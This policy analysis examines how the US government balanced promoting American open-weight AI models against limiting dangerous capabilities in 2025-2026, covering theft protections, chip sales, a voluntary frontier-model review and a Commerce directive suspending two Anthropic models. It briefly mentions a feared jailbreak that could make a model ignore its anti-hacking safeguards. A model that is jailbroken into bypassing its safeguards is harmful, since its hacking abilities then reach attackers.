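It would also exclude developers who start from someone else's model. Filtering and GRAM work only when used during the main stage of training, so a startup that adapted Kimi K3, as Harvey did for its legal model, could not comply. The startup would need a good filtered American model to start from.

Competing models without such limits would remain available. Most businesses would never notice that a model lacked knowledge of virology, so a filtered American model could still attract them on quality and price. But a biologist or a terrorist might choose a Chinese model instead, so filtering would help mainly if American open models took the lead, which is the Action Plan's goal. They could then lead in general use without also being the most capable at helping people make pathogens.

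Public computing may be too weak an incentive to achieve this. Amazon, which published the best American open model of December 2026, has its own data centers and would not need the government's help. The condition would apply mainly to universities and startups, which are the least likely to train a model dangerous enough to need it.

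## What the government did when the two aims collided

No technique yet lets a developer publish a highly capable model while reliably withholding its dangerous abilities. A government that wants both to promote open models and to contain those abilities will therefore sometimes have to choose. The Trump administration faced several such choices in 2026. Its decisions are better evidence of its motives than its speeches, because some of them required it to give something up. But many decisions serve both aims and so can't show which matters more to the government. Protecting American laboratories from Chinese hackers, for example, helps both market share and nonproliferation.

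### The two halves of the plan in practice

Congress did more to protect frontier model weights than to support open-weight models. In December 2025 it passed the annual defense authorization act, which directs the head of the National Security Agency (NSA) to write guidance on defending AI against theft or sabotage by hostile states, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). The NSA is to share classified and unclassified versions with other agencies, researchers and companies, according to WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025). Companies do not have to follow the guidance.

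The enacted text, which AGORA reproduces, refers to "technology theft by nation-state adversaries" and does not mention terrorists or criminals. That wording fits a concern about competition with China slightly better than a fear of misuse, but it is weak evidence because hostile states are also the thieves that laboratories are least able to stop.

Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) explain in *The NDAA* that another section of the act requires the Defense Department to develop cybersecurity and physical security standards for AI and apply them to contractors that develop, deploy, store or host it. Any frontier laboratory that sells to the Pentagon might eventually have to meet these standards. But the standards are meant to reduce risks to the department, and Congress told officials to weigh their benefits against any slowdown in AI development. Basumallik and colleagues expect the department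 to favor speed, since Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had written in a January memo that "speed wins".

The White House issued its own instruction on June 5, 2026, in a memorandum on AI in the national security agencies. Bluhm (2026), writing for the AI security company HiddenLayer, notes that the memorandum directs officials to secure advanced AI systems and specifically mentions malicious distillation.

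The government did less for open models. In August 2026 the White House published a strategy that lists 15 technologies critical to national security. *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* (Stan, 2026) found no reference to open weights or open-source software in the strategy's 24 pages, although AI has its own entry with 12 subfields. The omission may mean little, because the White House describes the lists as incomplete and its science office was still due to publish a separate AI plan. But the Action Plan had called open models geostrategically valuable only 13 months earlier. That summer Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, said the administration was "extremely interested in looking at ways to build US open source", according to Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free*, which suggests that it had not yet found many.

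In a dispute over chips, the administration put sales ahead of both keeping advanced computing from China and improving American access to it, which the plan had promised. A bill in Congress would have required chipmakers to offer advanced chips to American companies before selling them to China and other countries of concern. This could have helped the startups and laboratories the plan was meant to supply. WilmerHale notes that the proposal reportedly met strong opposition inside the White House, and Congress left it out of the defense act. President Trump then approved sales to China of the H200, a much more advanced chip than the one he had cleared that summer.

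The administration also set up a program to promote AI exports. *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (Winter-Levy and Tawil, 2026) warned that the program could end up approving deals that companies would have made anyway.

### The order of June 2

Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to withhold Claude Mythos from the public changed the discussion in Washington. On his first day in office, Trump had rescinded President Biden's order asking developers for safety evaluations. Fifteen months later, his staff were considering giving the government a formal role in vetting new models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*. In May, the Commerce Department signed agreements to test powerful models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

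The National Association of Manufacturers' *Trump Signs AI Model Executive Order* describes a split between officials who wanted more oversight and officials who wanted to remove every barrier to deployment. In May, David Sacks urged Trump to shelve a draft of the order, and Trump canceled the signing planned for May 21. Trump explained that America was ahead of China and he did not want to get "in the way of that lead", Fortune reported. The draft had given the government 90 days with a model before publication. The final order reduced this to about a month, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

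Trump signed the order on June 2, though some reports say June 3. The official text appears in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It makes the director of the NSA responsible for setting a classified threshold of hacking ability, above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The developer of such a model may then volunteer for a review with three steps:

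- The developer asks the government whether its model meets the threshold.
- The government gets access for up to 30 days before the developer shares the model with other trusted partners.
- The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that they can strengthen critical infrastructure before everyone else has the model.

Trump also told agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate. Toner recommends this kind of preparation.

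The final order doesn't distinguish between open and closed models. It says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes a mandatory license for the "publication, release, or distribution" of a model, which would include posting the model's weights online. Sacks, who had opposed the May draft, praised the final order because companies could comply "without delaying new model releases".

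Officials who cared mainly about market share could accept this arrangement because it was short and optional. For people worried about proliferation, a threshold based on dangerous ability was progress, but developers could decline to take part. The order also dealt only with hacking, so it would not cover a model that could help someone make a pathogen unless the model was also good at breaking into computers.

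### The directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to "suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by any foreign national", according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had launched Fable 5 three days earlier. Because it couldn't check every customer's nationality in real time, it disabled both models for everyone.

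The government was concerned about a possible jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards, in this case the ones against hacking. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?*, describe the directive as the first time the United States had applied export controls to a model instead of to chips. (The 2025 diffusion rule included controls on weights, but Commerce never enforced them.)

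The directive did not formally contradict the June 2 order, because that order said only that its own section created no licensing power, and Commerce relied on older export laws. Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which lets it privately tell a single company that the company now needs a license for a particular export.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* questions whether the laws cited in the letter authorize its restrictions. The letter cited a regulation on military intelligence in countries such as Russia, China and Venezuela, but it restricted foreigners from every country and identified no military use. It also cited a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology. Even if the models qualified as controlled technology, Commerce would still have to show that a customer who sends a question and reads the answer has received an export.

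Sharing technology inside the United States can count as a "deemed export" only if the technology is released to a foreigner. Anthropic's customers never saw the weights, and Commerce has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The department could reply that customers can extract a model's abilities through distillation. The essay counters that programmers can sometimes reconstruct source code from a finished program, yet the regulations don't treat giving a foreigner the finished program as a deemed export.

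Nonproliferation also doesn't fully explain the focus on nationality. If a jailbreak made Fable 5 dangerous, an American criminal could have used it as easily as a foreign one. Commerce may have wanted a general suspension and used export law, which mostly governs what foreigners receive, because it was the only power it had. The effect was the same as a general suspension, since Anthropic had to disable the models for everyone.

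### What the shutdown cost

Foreign businesses and government users lost access without warning and had no remedy under their contracts, as *Sovereign by necessity?* notes. Competitors took advantage at once. The day after the directive, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under a permissive license and advertised it as a model without borders that any company could run on its own machines. The next day, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published an open model based on Alibaba's Qwen. The Japanese company Sakana promoted Fugu Ultra as offering "frontier capability without the risk of export controls".

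Graylin and Rosenwasser treat all three as responses to the directive. That is plausible for the advertising, but Z.ai must have trained GLM-5.2 well before June 12. The shutdown gave these companies a sales argument for models they already had.

Even Palantir, an American contractor, made the same argument, advising customers around the world to use open-weight models so that they could "control their fate". RUSI expected other countries to rely more on open weights and on their own models. Singapore's national program already builds on Qwen, and a group of British companies had just announced plans for a "fully sovereign" frontier model.

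Nobody has measured how much market share was lost because of the directive. Open models had been gaining share on OpenRouter for months before June, so their later growth isn't necessarily due to the shutdown. A lasting loss of trust would appear slowly, as foreign governments and companies signed new contracts.

One of Graylin and Rosenwasser's criticisms seems overstated. They argue that a ban on foreign nationals would lock most engineers at American laboratories out of their own best models, because up to 70% of technical staff at leading laboratories were born abroad. But according to the Harvard Law Review essay, the directive's definition exempts citizens and lawful residents, who must include many of those engineers.

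Commerce had reversed the decision on Fable 5 by July 1, but its reasons are unclear. Trump met Amodei and other executives around the G7 summit in June and afterward said that Anthropic was no longer a national security threat. RUSI also reported that the White House and Anthropic were working on a way to judge the severity of flaws in AI models. On June 23, the company Legion Legaltech sued the government over the directive. The government may have decided that the flaw was minor, that the commercial damage was too great, or that it might lose in court.

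Graylin and Rosenwasser add that the administration had extended restrictions to OpenAI's GPT-5.6. These limits were probably brief, because GPT-5.6 Sol was on the market by about July 9. But they make it less likely that the June directive was only part of a feud with Anthropic, since OpenAI had no comparable quarrel with the government. The Pentagon had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" earlier in the year, after a dispute over the use of its models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. RUSI saw the directive partly as a way of making an example of the company.

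### Whether to ban Chinese open models

In July the debate moved from American closed models to Chinese open ones. Tech Policy Press reports that some officials suggested export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open models, in retaliation for alleged distillation of American models. Those suggestions prompted the industry letter of July 24.

Truth on the Market says the most plausible case for restrictions is a trade argument. Dean Ball, a former White House official, had attributed China's release of free models partly to its usual strategy of exporting aggressively, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had begun to speak in similar terms. The argument is that free Chinese models, like steel sold abroad below cost, take customers from American companies, which then have less money to train the next frontier model. Truth on the Market replies that if customers prefer the free product,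 the frontier model is not worth its price to them.

Neither side of that exchange depends on what the models can do. A government could ban a harmless Chinese chatbot because its makers had distilled an American model, and the ban would not affect a dangerous model that a Chinese company had trained without distillation. A ban also would not stop terrorists, as Amodei had pointed out. The main proposals in July were therefore about competition, even where their supporters spoke of security.

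Some limits on Chinese models already existed. The defense act of 2025 bars the Pentagon and its contractors from using DeepSeek and other AI from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, with waivers for purposes such as research. It also requires the intelligence agencies to remove DeepSeek from their systems. These rules protect government networks from suppliers that Washington distrusts, but they don't stop anyone else from obtaining the models.

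Nvidia, a chipmaker and leading American developer of open models, lobbied top officials. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Bessent, Lutnick and Trump in late July, according to *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell 2026). Opponents of restrictions also worried that the restrictions would spread to American models. Just Security argued in August that shutting down American open-weight development probably wouldn't slow China and would shift the global spread of open AI toward Chinese models.

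No general ban on Chinese models had taken effect by late November, when they still accounted for most of the traffic among OpenRouter's leading models. A ban might have helped the American developers that were losing customers to Chinese models, but it would also have hurt American companies that build on those models, such as Harvey.

### The exemption for open models

The June order gave agencies 60 days to design the voluntary review. On August 4, officials described the result to executives from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies. The next day, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) and other reports said that open models were exempt. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) specified that the exemption was for open models made by American companies. People familiar with the meeting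 told Mitchell that officials were considering extending the framework to open models later.

The White House did not publish the framework, so the exemption is known only from news reports and its exact terms are not public. Officials said they withheld the framework for national security reasons and because it was still changing. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, accepted that the tests themselves might need to be secret but saw "no good reason to hide how the program works". Some executives also complained that they had received little guidance.

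Tech Brew suggested two reasons for it. Anyone who downloads a model can remove its safeguards, which would make a safety review fairly pointless. The administration may also have wanted to encourage American open models in order to compete with Chinese ones, and Tech Brew considered this reason more likely.

The first reason is not very convincing. The review measures a model's hacking ability, which is useful to know whether the safeguards last or fail. Its main benefit is giving defenders time, which they need more when nobody can withdraw the model. Testing an open model before release is also feasible. The American and British government institutes published their assessment of Kimi K3 on July 23, four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights.

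Under the reported exemption, the government would ask to see a dangerous closed model up to 30 days before trusted partners received it but would not ask to see an equally dangerous open one, although one would expect the opposite based on the danger.

### From September to December

The White House was still keeping the framework secret in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden as concerns about threats mount*. This makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether officials have since extended the framework to open models.

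On September 29 the White House announced an executive order on "super intelligence" and an accord with the industry. The vice president emphasized that the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). The government was still relying on cooperation, as it had before the June directive.

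The same day, Khawam argued that export controls can reduce the risks of open models only at the right chokepoints. Computing power is the most obvious of these. In November, a Commerce Department rule tightened controls on chips and rented computing power, as the law firm Wiley describes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. The same rule deleted the old control on closed weights. The government ended the year with stricter limits on the chips and computing power used to train and run models, and no standing export control specifically on the models themselves.

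### What each rationale would have predicted

The table compares these decisions with what a government would probably have done if it had cared only about market share or only about nonproliferation. Few officials care about only one of these, but the comparison shows which events are informative.

| Event | Market share alone | Nonproliferation alone | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection from theft, December 2025 | Guard against foreign competitors | Guard against any thief, including terrorists | Congress ordered guidance on theft by hostile states |
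| H200 chips for China, December 2025 | Approve sales | Refuse sales | Trump approved sales |
| Executive order, June 2 | Keep any review short and optional | Require tests above a threshold | Optional review of up to 30 days, with a classified threshold |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 12 | Keep selling abroad | Suspend access for everyone | Commerce barred foreigners, and Anthropic disabled the models worldwide |
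| Reversal, by July 1 | Restore sales quickly | Restore access once the flaw is fixed | Commerce reversed the decision on Fable 5, for unclear reasons |
| GPT-5.6, by July 1 | Set no limits | Limit access while defenders prepare | The administration set limits, probably for a short time |
| Chinese open models, July | Restrict them, or promote American ones | Limit dangerous models from any country | Officials discussed restrictions, and no general ban followed |
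| Testing framework, August | Exempt American open models | Include open models, with the strictest tests | Officials exempted American open models, perhaps temporarily |
| Remote computing rule, November | Unclear, since renting earns money but helps Chinese competitors | Tighten controls | Commerce tightened controls |

The June directive is the strongest evidence that market share was not the government's only motive, because it took two leading American products off the world market and gave foreign customers a reason to choose Chinese ones. Nonproliferation does not seem to have been the only motive either. The strongest evidence for this is the August exemption, which covered the models whose spread nobody can reverse.

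Together, the directive and the exemption can be evidence that the government was pursuing both market share and nonproliferation. Suppose an observer gives equal weight to three explanations: market share alone, nonproliferation alone, and a mixture of the two. The observer thinks the directive had a 10% chance of happening under the first, 60% under the second and 40% under the third. For the exemption, the chances are 80%, 10% and 50%. If the two events are independent under each explanation, the chances of seeing both are 8%, 6% and 20%. The observer should then raise the probability of the mixture from one-third to about 59%.

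Those numbers are invented, and different ones would give a different answer. The example shows only that two surprises in opposite directions can support a third explanation. The mixed explanation also has an unfair advantage, because "some of each" fits almost any decision. It is more informative if it specifies when one aim prevails over the other, and there have been several attempts to do this.

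### Other explanations for the pattern

The decisions may have come from different officials. Sacks opposed the May draft and warned repeatedly against restrictions. Lutnick signed the June directive, and Bessent took a hard line on Chinese distillation. Cairncross worked on defending networks and promoted American open models. If each prevailed in turn, the record would look inconsistent even though every official had a consistent view. The reported quarrel over the May draft and the speed of the June reversal support this explanation. If it is right, the policy may not have had a single motive. But Trump could have overruled any of these officials, so the outcomes show what he was willing to accept.

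Because the framework is voluntary, the exemption matters less than it first appears. A closed developer can decline the review, and an open developer could presumably ask CAISI to test its model anyway, so the exemption changes little in law. But companies that want federal contracts, or remember what happened to Anthropic, have reason to agree when the government requests a review, and the government chose not to request one from open developers.

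The law better explains why the government didn't issue a directive against an open model. Export regulations exclude software that is already widely available, which is a plausible defense even for Fable 5, according to the Harvard Law Review essay. The exclusion fits an open model far better because anyone can obtain a copy. Commerce might send a letter before the weights are published, but it would then have to argue that posting a file online is an export. Congress also barred the use of the president's emergency economic powers against "informational materials". Legion Legaltech argues in its suit that this protection covers Fable 5, and it might apply at least as well to published weights.

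Constitutional doubts are another reason not to restrict open developers. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, writes that it is unclear whether weights count as speech, but that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections regardless. American courts are especially suspicious of rules that require permission before publication, so a cautious government lawyer would probably advise against making an open developer the first test case.

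But neither legal obstacle explains the August exemption. The government doesn't need any power over publication to ask a developer for an early look at a model. It could have invited open developers on the same terms as closed ones without raising a First Amendment problem or stretching export law. The exemption is therefore more revealing than the lack of any order against an open model, because officials chose to forgo an easy way to learn about dangerous open releases in advance.

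The government may have exempted open models because it thought American ones were too weak to matter. In August the strongest open models were Chinese, and a voluntary American review wouldn't have reached those anyway. If American open models were below the review's threshold, they would have been left out even without an exemption. But the threshold is classified, so a startup or a university can't tell by itself whether it needs to approach the government. A blanket exemption spares developers of weak models that uncertainty. The promise to reconsider the exemption is also consistent with a government waiting for American open models to improve.

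Raschka's estimate of Ergo's lag implies that Ergo, which Amazon published on December 1, matched the best closed models available around June 9, the day Anthropic launched Fable 5. By that measure, Amazon gave everyone a model with roughly the same general capability as one that the Commerce Department had tried to keep from foreigners six months earlier. If anyone in the government objected, they did not stop the release.

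The comparison is limited because Ergo may be weaker than Fable 5 at hacking, which was Commerce's concern, and because blocking Ergo would have protected very little once Kimi K3.1 Pro was public. A government that wanted only to give defenders a head start could consistently have restricted Fable 5 in June and ignored Ergo in December. The administration has not yet faced the harder case, in which an American company wants to publish a model that is better at hacking than any the public can already download.
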